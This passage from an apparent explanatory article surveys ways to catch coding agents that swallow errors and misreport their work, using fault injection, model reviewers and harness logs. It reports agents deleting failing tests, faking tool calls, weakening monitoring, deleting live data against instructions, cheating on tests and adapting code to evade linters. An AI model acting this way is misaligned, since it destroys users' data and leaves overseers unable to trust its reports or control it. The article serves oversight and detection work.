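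Injection missed code that no test reached, and GPT-4 missed retries in large files. In eight of injection's 21 false alarms, the program did retry without pausing, as reported, but it changed something small between attempts, such as trying another machine, so it may not have needed to pause. Of GPT-4's 60 false alarms, 29 concerned files with no retry code, and 16 arose because GPT-4 couldn't see a relevant function in another file.

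Each technique also found bugs that the others were not designed to find. Only injection exposed the five cases in which a program retried and then went wrong in some other way. Inconsistent decisions about whether to retry turned up only in the CodeQL comparison, because a test that injects an error can't determine whether the program should retry after that error.

*Large-Scale Analysis of Framework-Specific Exceptions in Android Apps* (2018) compared four static tools with three runtime tools that operate an app automatically. The static tools were ineffective at finding framework-specific exceptions and raised many false alarms. The runtime tools found many of these exceptions but were weak on errors involving databases and concurrency. Such tools mainly detect crashes, so they would probably miss an exception the app swallowed.

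Language models can reduce the work of setting up fault injection. In *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026), a model generated faults to insert into OpenStack, software for running a private cloud. The generated faults caused a wider range of failures than a fixed catalogue, though the catalogue was easier to control and repeat. With either approach, the tester still has to confirm that the fault took effect and define what counts as a failure.

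Models can also filter a static checker's warnings. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) examined 433 warnings at Tencent, of which 328 were false. Techniques that combined static analysis with a model removed 94% to 98% of the false warnings and kept most of the real bugs. A similar filter in *Minimizing False Positives in Static Bug Detection via LLM-Enhanced Path Feasibility Analysis* (2025) kept 42 of 45 real bugs.

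These filters may work less well on suppressed errors. The Tencent warnings concerned mistakes such as dividing by zero, which is wrong in any program. Whether a lookup is allowed to return 0 depends on the shop's standard, so the model would also need that standard as input.

### Language models as reviewers

A third method, besides rules and tests, is to have a model review the code. It may correctly accept a default of 0 for a word count and flag it for a price, which a rule about the shape of a handler can't do. In principle, it could find all six versions of the price lookup without running any of them.

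*AIRA* gives some reason for caution about using models to review code. In its small comparison on three files, MiniMax-M2 passed 17 of the 22 checks that the scanner had marked as failed. It consistently passed the checks for swallowed exceptions and scattered fallbacks. Parris concludes that models accept in review the same patterns they produce when writing code.

One model and three files are weak evidence for that conclusion, especially as nobody established which of the scanner's verdicts were correct. Parris also had the model review a project of 1,124 files. The model found nothing, while the scanner reported 3,297 findings, but the prompt was cut off because it was too long, so the model didn't see all the code.

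More recent models are much better at finding bugs in general. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 changes to open-source projects, each containing a bug that developers later identified and fixed. Claude Opus 5 described the bug in one of its top five comments in 71.9% of cases. Its reviews cost an average of $2.97 and took about ten minutes per change. Claude Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, described the bug in 47.7% of cases.

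Claude Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught, but only 64.2% of those they had missed. The second figure is probably the better guide for suppressed errors, which are easy to overlook. The agents' performance was up to 25.5% lower on a large company's private code, partly because fewer of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines. An overseer can often see a new handler in the changed lines, but may have to read the calling code to judge whether its default is safe.

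The reviewers in this study could run the code but did so in only about 8% of their steps, so they worked mostly as a static check. They opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for security flaws. Eight models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in the right file but described the wrong mechanism. An overseer who tests the code after such a report, instead of only judging the model's explanation, might still find the real flaw.

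Other benchmarks give lower figures. In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), the best systems detected only about a third of the known bugs, though the models were older and the simplest reviewers made a single pass over the changed lines. Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1% of the bugs even though 78.0% of its comments were useful, so useful comments are weak evidence that a reviewer is catching the bugs that matter.

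*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether comments from four review tools led a coding agent to fix the issues that human reviewers had raised. Together, the tools' comments led to fixes for 41.5% of those issues. Error handling made up a similar share of the tools' comments and the human reviewers', so the tools don't seem to overlook it. But the detection rates in all these studies cover many kinds of bugs, so the rate for swallowed errors could be higher or lower.

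False alarms are harder to compare. In *SWR-Bench* (2025), only about 15% of GPT-5's comments matched a change people had judged necessary, although some of the rest may have been valid. Anthropic's *Code Review* gives each finding a confidence score from 0 to 100 and by default posts only those that score at least 80. This spares developers many false alarms, but someone auditing payment code might prefer a lower threshold.

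How well a model predicts exceptions can depend heavily on the prompt. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), GPT-5.2 predicted what short programs would do with inputs that caused exceptions. It was right about 15% of the time when the prompt didn't mention exceptions, and about 81% of the time when the prompt included an instruction and an example about them. An overseer should therefore ask about suppressed errors explicitly. Anthropic's *PR Review Toolkit* has a separate reviewer for this, called Silent Failure Hunter.

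Overseers can test a reviewer by planting swallowed errors in a copy of the code, but the results may overstate how well it catches real ones. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) found that models performed far worse on real changes than on artificial bugs. In the same tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 beat the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it is worth trying a cheap model before paying for an expensive one.

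### When the author adapts to the check

The human programmers in the outage study had no particular reason to evade Aspirator, which didn't exist when they wrote their code. An agent may have a reason to evade a check if its training rewards it for passing.

Suppose an agent's code contains 100 swallowed errors and a linter flags 60 of them. After more training, the linter flags none. The agent may have learned to handle those 60 errors properly, or to write the same mistakes in forms the linter doesn't detect. The linter's report would be the same either way, but fault injection could distinguish the two cases, because about 40 swallowed errors would remain in the first and all 100 in the second.

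Pattern rules are the easiest check to satisfy without improving anything, because they constrain only the form of the code. Fault injection tests how the program behaves when something fails. If the database fails and the checkout receives a proper error, the overseer has the behavior they wanted, whatever the author intended. But an agent that can predict the injected errors may handle only those and keep swallowing the rest.

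Model reviewers also read text the author wrote, which can mislead them. Yang and colleagues describe a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, in which a comment and the change's description both stated what a condition was meant to do. The condition did something else, and every model endorsed it. Nothing suggests that anyone meant to mislead the reviewers. But if an agent's reward depended on a reviewer's approval, training could favour reassuring comments without anybody planning it.

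An overseer can have the model review the code without the author's comments and description, then with them, and examine any finding that disappears. Keeping some checks out of the agent's training and feedback also helps. If linter warnings fall by 90% while the share of injected errors that go unreported hardly changes, the agent has probably just learned to avoid the warnings. That comparison stops working once the agent is also trained on the injected errors.

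### Which checks to do first

With a small budget, an overseer might work in this order:

1. List the few operations where a false value would do the most harm, such as looking up prices and charging cards, and decide what each should do when it fails.
2. Run an ordinary linter on every change, along with a text search for shell commands that discard errors. Count new exemptions as findings.
3. For each operation on the list, write tests that make it fail once, make it fail permanently, and remove the data it needs. Check what the calling code receives.
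4. Ask a strong language model to list every place in the change where a failure turns into an ordinary value. Confirm its important findings with a test.
5. Add a check to the live system that performs one of the listed operations and compares the result with a known answer.

The linter comes early because it takes almost no resources to run. The tests come before the model because they can find all six versions of the price lookup, provided they include the nightly shell command. The model is mainly useful for looking for similar mistakes in the rest of the code, where nobody has written such tests.

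With a larger budget, the overseer can add:

1. Fault injection throughout the existing tests, run overnight, with a count of lost errors and a list of handlers that never ran. New tests should start with those handlers.
2. Cross-function tracing for important values, with a model to filter the warnings. A person should check a sample of the warnings it discards, since such filters lose some real bugs.
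3. More thorough model reviews. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Yang and colleagues raised the detection rate by about five percentage points just by asking for a more comprehensive list, at roughly the same cost. Pooling three reviews raised it by about 3.5 points at 3.6 times the cost. The longer list hardly helped Claude Opus 5, so it is best to test such changes on the model in use.
4. A set of injected errors that the agent never sees in training or feedback, to detect whether it is adapting to the other checks.
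5. A test copy that runs for days under realistic work while several things fail at once. This is expensive, but it has the best chance of finding complex bugs like those behind a third of the catastrophic failures.

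## Checking an agent's run and its report against the record

The checks so far examine the code an agent delivers, but an overseer also has to decide whether to believe the agent's account of its work. An agent can write a sound price lookup and still report tests it never ran, or fail to mention a command that damaged something else. An overseer can usually find either problem in a record of the run, but not in the finished code.

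In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, tried out Replit's coding agent. *AI Agent掩盖错误风险* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, reports that he told the agent to freeze the code, but it deleted live data that included records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. It also invented about 4,000 records of people and wrote reports that presented an unsolved bug as solved. It then told him that nobody could recover the deleted data, although a rollback was possible. Replit confirmed the incident and strengthened its safeguards.

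This account is second-hand, but it shows how a user can check an agent's claim against a record. If the log of the agent's commands contained no attempt at a rollback, the claim that recovery was impossible was unsupported, and Lemkin could have treated it as a guess.

### What the harness should record

The harness is the natural place to keep the record because it runs each command and receives the result before the model does. The agent writes its own plan and report, but not this log. For each run, the harness should save:

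- every command in full, with the exit status of each program in a pipeline;
- how many tests ran, passed, failed and were skipped;
- which files changed, from a comparison of the project before and after each step;
- a fingerprint of the files at each test run, which is a short code computed from their contents;
- the same details for any subagents, the helper agents to which the main agent delegates work.

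The separate exit statuses would have exposed the pyflow test runs in which pytest failed but `tail` succeeded. Comparing the files matters because an agent can change them with shell commands as well as its editing tool. Subagents' activity is easy to miss because some harnesses store it in separate files.

*Agentic process evidence* (2026) gives an example of such a record. The record lists the harness and its version, the model, and the commit that the session produced, followed by timestamped events for each prompt and tool call.

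The agent should not be able to edit the record. In October 2026, OpenAI reported cases in which its agents had weakened the monitoring meant to oversee them. An agent may also try to fool whoever reads the log. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a test. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

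The system in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) numbers each record and sends it to a database that never overwrites anything, so a deleted record leaves a gap in the numbering. But the company that provides the agent also controls the database, so the user can hold signed checkpoints. If the stored records no longer match a checkpoint, the system rules against the company. A crash can still erase records that the software has not yet sent.

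### Matching the report to the record

With a record in hand, an overseer can check a report as follows:

1. List every claim in the report that somebody could check, such as an action, a number, a test result or a statement that something works.
2. Look for a record of each claim, and confirm that it concerns the same files, the same version and the same conditions.
3. Mark the claim as supported, contradicted or unverified. A claim with no matching record is unverified, however confident it sounds.
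4. Then work in the other direction. List every non-zero exit status, failed or deleted test, and unexpected file change, and confirm that the agent either resolved it or reported it.
5. For an unverified claim that affects a decision, run the missing check.

Suppose the owner of the shop asks an agent to repair the price lookup, and the agent reports: "`get_price` now raises an error if the connection drops. All tests pass. The nightly price update works, and I checked the basket page in a browser." The harness recorded these steps:

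| Step | Action | Exit status | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edit `prices.py` | None | 14 lines changed |
| 2 | Run all tests | 1 | 212 ran, 3 failed |
| 3 | Edit `test_prices.py` | None | 3 tests deleted |
| 4 | Run all tests | 0 | 209 ran, none failed |
| 5 | Edit `prices.py` | None | 2 lines changed |
| 6 | Run the price update with `\|\| true` | 0 | No output |

None of the four claims survives the comparison.

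| Claim | Closest record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `get_price` raises an error if the connection drops | Steps 1 and 5 changed the code, but no step is known to have dropped the connection | Unverified |
| All tests pass | Step 4, which came before the last edit | Unverified for the delivered version |
| The nightly update works | Step 6, whose command returns zero even if the update fails | Unverified |
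| The agent checked the basket page | None | Unverified |

Going through the record in the other direction reveals the most serious problem, which is that the agent deleted three failing tests and didn't mention it. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a similar real case, in which an agent had to convert a set of tests and deleted one that it couldn't get to work. The agent acknowledged the deletion in its reasoning, but wrote "Integration Tests Converted" with a green tick in its report.

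A program can do some of the matching. This function decides whether the record supports the claim that all tests pass:

```python
def tests_claim_supported(steps, tests_at_start):
    edits = [s.number for s in steps if s.kind == "edit"]
    runs = [s for s in steps if s.kind == "tests"]
    if not runs:
        return False
    last = runs[-1]
    return (last.number > max(edits, default=0)
            and last.exit_status == 0
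            and last.failed == 0
            and last.passed >= tests_at_start > 0)
```

For the shop's record it returns `False`, because step 5 came after the last test run and 209 is less than 212. The comparison with the starting number is crude. A mismatch should prompt a question, since an agent can have a good reason to delete a test. Matching numbers don't rule out tampering, since an agent can replace a useful test with an empty one.

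*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) accepts an agent's claim of verification only if a relevant check ran after the final change to the source code. In two sets of 510 runs each, 22 and 32 runs contained claims that failed this standard. In *AgentSWE* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reported that a program it had built produced the required output in both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. Hashing the files at each test and comparing the hashes with those of the delivered files would detect this automatically.

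An agent's report can rely on a genuine result that applies to something else. Yang and colleagues' study of unfaithful work reports describes an agent that pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The service had passed a health check, but the result listed an older version, and the new one had not started.

An overseer also needs to decide what counts as a check. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) counts running a test, querying a live service, or opening a finished file to look for an expected property. It doesn't count a statement that something "looks correct", or commands the agent ran before it had produced anything to check. A narrow check counts only for the property it examines, so opening `prices.py` can confirm that the file contains `raise PriceUnavailable` but not that the checkout receives the exception.

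A second agent can run the missing checks. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes one instructed to use the product as its users would and to work out the right answer independently. If it can't run a decisive check, it must report "unverified" and give the reason. It must also report problems without repairing them, which preserves the evidence of what the first agent delivered.

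### How often reports mislead

The most controlled figures come from OverclaimBench, which Smyth and colleagues built to test a single kind of claim. They gave agents a set of files to review and used the record to see which ones the agents had read. The five tasks were to plan a software team's work from its backlog, check a collection of mathematical proofs, look for security flaws in a billing service, review an infrastructure configuration, and decide whether a payments service was ready for release. The files were short enough for each model to read in full.

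The researchers tested 12 models with 20 runs per task, though Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks. Their test for whether an agent had read a file was lenient, requiring only that a single line unique to that file appear in the output of one of the agent's tools. A language model then compared the agent's final response with the list of unread files.

| Result | Runs | Share of all 1,140 |
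|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% |
| Left files unread without disclosing it | 213 | 18.7% |
| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% |

Agents left files unread in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of those runs were misleading because the agent either made a false claim or didn't mention the unread files. The rate ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents read more files when they were required to use subagents, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading. This fits Greenblatt's account of apparent-success-seeking, though the experiment didn't test what caused the behaviour.

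Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had read something from every file. Agents that admitted leaving files unread missed even more, 76.8%. False claims of a complete review are still harmful, because they give users no warning that the files need another look.

These rates apply to long and tedious reviews. The researchers made the tasks demanding partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have made the results worse for Claude models.

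Studies of real work give very different figures. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 sessions. Some came from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers agreed to share, and the rest came from Transluce's own staff. A language model judged overselling to be severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed evidence of malicious intent, or had significant consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into live use. It found severe overselling in 1.8% of the public sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's own.

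Yang and colleagues also used SWE-chat but checked individual claims in the agents' reports. They randomly selected 500 sessions, took one report from each where possible, and kept 435 that described work on a task. One researcher compared each report with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another verified the judgments. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or it went beyond what the records established. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more.

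In a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported, 69.3% overstated the agent's success, often after it had done real work. One agent ran a 19-millisecond test of a plugin with an imitation of the program it belonged to and reported that the plugin should start normally, but the plugin hung as soon as the user tried it. Dealing with a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, although half the cases took less than six minutes.

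Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much reports leave out. They examined all 5,851 sessions in their version of SWE-chat, which contained 355,942 tool calls, and used a language model to extract the claims from each final report. A report referred to only about one action in eleven. A model reconstructing the types of action from the report alone recovered roughly a fifth of the log. Neither result differed for sessions that users later had to correct, so the length of an account isn't a useful warning sign.

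The same study compared reports with the agents' earlier plans. Overall, reports didn't resemble the plan more than the actual work, but they leaned more towards the plan the further the work departed from it. An overseer should therefore be careful with a report that reads like a completed to-do list, especially if the log shows that the agent changed course.

### Why the rates differ so much

Here are the main figures together:

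| Study | Sample | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | 774 incomplete reviews in a test | False claims of completeness, or silence about unread files | 80.4% |
| Yang and colleagues | 435 reports from public sessions | At least one false or unsupported claim | 37.2% |
| *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* | 4,788 public sessions | Severe overselling | 1.8% |
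| *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* | 3,627 of Transluce's own sessions | Severe overselling | 0.1% |
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | 5,115 public sessions with usable reports | Actions that the report leaves out | About 91% of actions |

The 37.2% and the 1.8% both come from SWE-chat, so most of the difference between them probably reflects what the researchers counted. A report that gives the number of pending tasks as 14 when there are 10 contains an unfaithful claim, but not a severe one. If both figures are accurate and apply to similar sessions, about one in twenty reports with an unfaithful claim belongs to a severe case. Transluce also designed its judge to avoid false alarms about severe cases, so the judge may have missed some.

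The 1.8% and the 0.1% come from the same judge with the same rules, so this difference must come from the sessions themselves. Transluce's staff may have used different models, set different tasks or supervised their agents more closely, but the published results don't separate these possibilities.

The 80.4% excludes every run in which the agent read all the files. Across all 1,140 runs, 54.6% were misleading, and even that figure comes from tasks chosen because agents tend to cut corners on them. The 91% doesn't measure dishonesty, since a good summary of 60 actions might reasonably mention five and leave out harmless details such as a routine file search. Omitting a failed test, however, is error suppression.

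*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) examined 20,574 sessions and found that inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the episodes of misalignment. This is a share of episodes, so it doesn't measure how many sessions contained inaccurate self-reporting.

An overseer who receives 100 reports a week from work like that in SWE-chat might expect about 37 to contain something wrong or unsupported, and about two severe cases. That is too many for the overseer to check only the reports that seem suspicious. The overseer would do better to check the claims behind every decision to accept, merge or deploy something, and to leave minor counts unchecked.

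### Using a model to match claims

An overseer can save time on a long log by having a language model match the report's claims against it, but the results depend heavily on how the overseer sets up the check. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested a model on 99 claims that simple rules had failed to match, it accepted 37 of the 63 that a human reader had judged unsupported. They discarded the model's verdicts and published no conclusion about how often reports were false.

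Yang and colleagues' tool, FaithDetector, did much better. It uses GPT-6 Astra, with instructions based on the kinds of unfaithful claims the researchers had found. It lists the checkable claims in a report, compares each with the earlier records, and returns a verdict with the evidence. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same records and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

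The test covered 2,356 claims. The published rates imply that about 484 of them were unfaithful, which gives these approximate numbers:

| | FaithDetector | Simple question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found | 421 (87.0%) | 289 (59.7%) |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged | 42 | 78 |
| Share of flags that were right | 90.9% | 78.8% |

Asking the model specific questions about each claim in turn appears to cut misses by about two-thirds. The comparison changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which part of the method helped most. The people who annotated the claims also designed the detector, so the annotations and the detector may miss the same errors.

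One of FaithDetector's false alarms concerned a report that `npm install` had created a certain file. The file was absent before the command ran, the command succeeded, and it normally creates that file, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had looked for the file afterwards. An overseer might want that level of strictness for a live payment system.

Simple programs can check some claims without a model. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) rechecked ten claims of completed fixes in a live multi-agent system by looking for the code that each claim named and the place that called it. Four claims failed. Ten claims are far too few for a reliable failure rate, but the check takes little compute and catches fixes that exist only in the report or that no other code uses.

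### What a supported claim doesn't prove

Matching the report to the record shows whether the agent did what it reported, but the work can still be wrong. In *FeatureArc*'s multi-stage tasks, 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing also passed the hidden tests. For stages that followed a failed stage, the figure was 24.5%. Most of those agents could truthfully have reported that their tests passed.

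*Multi-step SWE* (2026), which also has agents build on their own code over many steps, gives an idea of how little a clean report is worth. Agents reported completion and named no shortcoming in 73% of the steps they passed and 52% of those they failed. If half of all steps succeed, a clean report raises the probability of success from 50% to only

0.73 / (0.73 + 0.52) ≈ 58%

In one run, Claude Fable 5.1's program for laying out web pages passed every public test but got the size of some elements wrong. Two of the public tests covered that kind of element, compared with 22 of the hidden tests. An honest report that all the public tests had passed would have matched the record, so the overseer still needs independent tests of the code. The record mainly helps to show which of those tests nobody has run.

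### When the agent's own tools lose the error

A report can also be wrong because the harness or another part of the system lost an error signal before the agent could use it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, studied bugs that appear only when a model responds in a particular way and the harness handles the response badly. They searched the public issue trackers of two coding agents, Codex and Gemini-CLI, and two agent-building toolkits, LangChain and CrewAI. After filtering 32,373 issues, they read 3,037 and found 255 such bugs.

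The most common symptom, in 108 of the 255 cases (42%), was a silent error, where the agent seemed to run normally but produced a wrong result with no exception or warning. Crashes were second, with 71 cases. In one silent error, Codex shortened a long conversation to save space, and the summary omitted the files the agent had already edited. The agent then made a new plan as if it had just started, and waited for the user. A list of file changes kept outside the conversation would have preserved the missing information.

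In 20 of the bugs, the model made a false statement about something it had done or observed, and 18 of these were silent. Codex gave one user a detailed account of starting a web application, opening the browser's developer tools, clearing the network log and inspecting a request. The user had never given it access to those tools, and the harness had recorded no such calls. Even a simple rule that matched each reported action to a tool call would have caught this.

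Chen and colleagues studied only bugs that somebody had reported and others had discussed, so the true share of silent errors may well be higher than 42%.

### Silent failures in a system that runs every day

Wu sorted the 22 silent failures in his personal assistant by how each one had escaped notice.

| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the environment | 1 | A monitoring script ran in development, but stopped working on the Mac that ran the live system |
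| Wrong assumptions in the design | 4 | A program read a model's answer by line number, so one missing line put text in the wrong fields |
| Swallowed or diluted errors | 5 | A provider's free quota ran out, but the alert contained only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
| Invented content | 4 | A model mixed an old system alert into its answer to an unrelated question |
| Missed operational steps and blind diagnostic tools | 8 | A finished daily job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

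The provider's response mentioned the quota, but three programs in a row each passed on less of that message, until the alert was useless. A rule that counts swallowed exceptions might have missed this, because each program had reported an error. The harness should save the original message along with each later program's version.

Wu calls the invented content "fail-plausible", because the system turns an error into something believable. The false news about a crisis at Hugging Face developed like this:

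1. A malformed character in some collected text cut off a request to a language model.
2. The server rejected the incomplete request with an error message.
3. A logging function printed that message to the program's normal output, where the results belonged.
4. The script that had called the program saved everything in the normal output as news.
5. Another model, asked to find themes in the news, found error messages and wrote an analysis of a platform in trouble.

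Wu stopped this chain of events by adding `>&2` to the logging function, so that its messages go to a separate channel for errors. Wu also added instructions against inventing facts, but regards them as the last line of defence. An overseer could apply the matching procedure here too, by asking which collected article each statement in the analysis came from, and would have traced the crisis to an error message.

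Reading the output had exposed most of the failures, through signs such as a digest that seemed shallow and an analysis that never arrived. Wu therefore now sets aside half an hour a week to read it as a user would, with no programming allowed. He acknowledges that he may be an unusually attentive user. He also has a language model criticise the previous day's output. The model has found real problems, including an invented statement, but it once reported that a text was cut short when it had been given only a sample.

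Wu also examined whether his automatic audit, a large set of rules about the system, could have prevented the first 15 incidents. The rules in place before each incident could not have fully prevented any of them, but could have given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, no rule covered that kind of problem. The rules he added afterwards would at least partly block 13 of the 15 (87%) from happening again.

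The zero is biased downward because an incident entered the study only if it had got past the automatic checks, which excluded anything the audit had prevented. The 87% is biased upward because he wrote the new rules with those incidents in front of him. He and his AI assistant also judged the audit of a system they had built together. Still, 12 unforeseen kinds of failure in 15 incidents are a good reason for an overseer to keep reading some of an agent's output in full, even when every claim in its report has a matching record.

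## Making it better for an agent to report a failure than to hide it

Overseers would spend less time checking code, runs and reports if agents reported their own failures. Whether an agent scores better by reporting a failure than by hiding it depends on how often the grader detects hidden errors, how heavily it penalises them, and how much it rewards honest reports. Users can influence an agent mainly through instructions. Harness builders can decide how errors reach the model and which answers to accept, and developers who train the model can change the rewards.

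### Instructions for a coding agent

Most coding agents read standing instructions from a file in the project. For the shop, these might be:

> - If an operation fails and you can't repair it, raise an error that the calling code will receive. A log line isn't enough.
> - Never make up a value, such as a price of 0, to stand in for one you couldn't get.
> - If some data must always exist, let the code fail when it is missing instead of adding a check that skips it.
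> - If you can't satisfy a test without breaking the specification, stop and explain why.

The user can also ask the agent to reread its changes afterward and replace any placeholder value with a descriptive error. An agent that overlooks an instruction while solving a problem may still notice the lapse when rereading is its only task.

No published experiment appears to have measured how much such instructions reduce swallowed errors. The closest evidence concerns cheating on tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written specification, so an agent could pass only by cheating, for instance by editing a test or writing code that recognised it.

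On short programming problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with loose instructions and 1% of the time with the strictest ones, which told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong. The rate for o3, an older OpenAI model, fell from over 85% to 33%. Both models still cheated on more than 85% of the problems when the instructions merely dropped the demand to pass all the tests, so they seem to have needed an explicit alternative to passing.

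Instructions had much less effect on tasks from real software projects. With strict instructions instead of looser ones, GPT-5's cheating rate on these tasks fell from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 55% to 50%. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may follow instructions better. But in the experiments by Hu and colleagues, instructions that prohibited hacking only delayed and reduced it while it was still rewarded.

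### Permission to give no answer

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) examined nine frameworks for building agents and found that none specified what an agent should do when a tool fails. It also tested agents on tasks where the only tool that could supply a value had failed. Whether the tool signalled its failure had the largest effect on how often agents made up the value. The researchers also developed a prompt that reduced dishonest answers roughly tenfold, even on kinds of tasks they had not used to develop it.

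The study of silent API failures by Dip and colleagues shows why a warning may not be enough. When the harness warned agents that a count had failed a consistency check, they still gave wrong answers in 70.1% of runs. They had noticed the warning, since their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the problem. Adding a short prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers to 18.2%. Apparently the agents had assumed they had to give a number.

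Permission reduced wrong answers only when combined with the check. With a prompt that allowed the same answer but gave no evidence of a fault, 73.3% of answers were wrong, about the same as with no prompt. The benefit also varied widely between models, with 0% to 59% of answers still wrong after both the warning and the permission. Dip and colleagues therefore prefer that the harness withhold the suspect count, which left at most 4% of answers wrong for any of the seven open models.

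The harness has to reject the bad value and also keep the agent from seeing it. In one version of the experiment, agents could still see the failed count but could submit only a count that had passed a check. Some kept sending different queries until one passed, and up to 24.8% of a model's answers were wrong. In another version, the harness repaired failed counts automatically. On new kinds of fault, 49 of its repairs were wrong but were labeled "verified", so a harness like this would itself suppress errors.

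Withholding also depends on a reliable check. On six new kinds of fault, some of which the check couldn't detect, withholding reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5% and halved the number of correct answers.

A coding agent needs a similar way to stop when a task is impossible. Zhong and colleagues let agents end the run and request human help by submitting a fixed phrase. On the real-project tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less, so builders should test such an option on the model they use.

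### How an error reaches the model

A model can respond differently to the same error message depending on where it appears in the conversation. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested this on 13 open models, using a note that described the failed call and advised the model to retry it, correct it, or stop and tell the user.

With no note added, Llama-3.3-70B stopped correctly in 95% of cases when it met an error it couldn't repair. The rate fell to 2% when the researchers deleted the failed call from the conversation and attached a note to the user's original request. It was 100% when they kept the failed call and put the same note in a new message after it.

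They also tried the successful arrangement with a real coding agent, Qwen Code, running on two models. The agent had to fetch data from a service, write a result file and run tests on it. In one condition the service refused access, so the agent could only produce a result file by making up the data.

| When the service refused access | With the note: both models | Without it: Qwen3-8B | Without it: Qwen3-32B |
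|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reported the problem | 12 of 12 runs | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Agent invented a result file | 0 of 12 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Average requests to the service | 1 | 7.7 | 3.8 |

The result is encouraging but comes from only one agent, two models and six tasks. Twelve successes in 12 independent runs would be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, and these runs were not fully independent because both models did the same tasks. When the service failed only temporarily, the note helped the larger model and seemed to hinder the smaller one.

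The note also has to give the right advice. On a public benchmark, the software that Woo and colleagues wrote to classify errors gave correct advice for 29.8% of the explicit errors, wrong advice for 3.9%, and none for the rest. Wrong advice, such as to retry a card payment that had timed out, could be costly for the shop. The tool that failed usually has the most information about what happened, so it should state which outcome in the shop's standard applies.

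### Rewards for more than passing the tests

Developers can grade how a solution works as well as whether it passes the tests. When Xiaomi trained a coding model on test results alone, its audits found that the model increasingly swallowed exceptions, relaxed validation and added speculative code to handle other versions of the software. When Xiaomi added a second grader that compared the passing solutions, the model tended to write smaller, more precise changes. These results are some of the most direct evidence that training on tests can lead a model to suppress errors, though Xiaomi published no rates, and the second grader judged several other qualities too.

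The grader marks down needless fallbacks, among other things, and shifts reinforcement towards the better solutions. Suppose 8 of 16 attempts pass, so each pass starts with an advantage of 0.5 and each failure with −0.5. If the grader gives four passes a quality factor of 1 and the other four, which swallow errors, a factor of 0.5, Xiaomi's formula changes their advantages to about 0.67 and 0.33. The clean solutions get twice as much reinforcement, but solutions that swallow errors still get a higher advantage than attempts that fail the tests.

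To change that, developers can raise the chance of detection with hidden tests that deliberately cause errors. The grader for `get_price` could disconnect the database and give a score of zero if the checkout still receives a price. This works best when an honest report also earns some credit. If the tests catch 80% of hidden errors, an agent that hides one gets an average of 20% of the reward for success, so giving 30% for an honest report is enough to make reporting the better choice.

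Zhong and colleagues found that agents almost never cheated successfully when they couldn't see the tests, but they also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Read-only access to the tests restored their performance and prevented them from editing the tests, but they could still write code that recognised particular tests.

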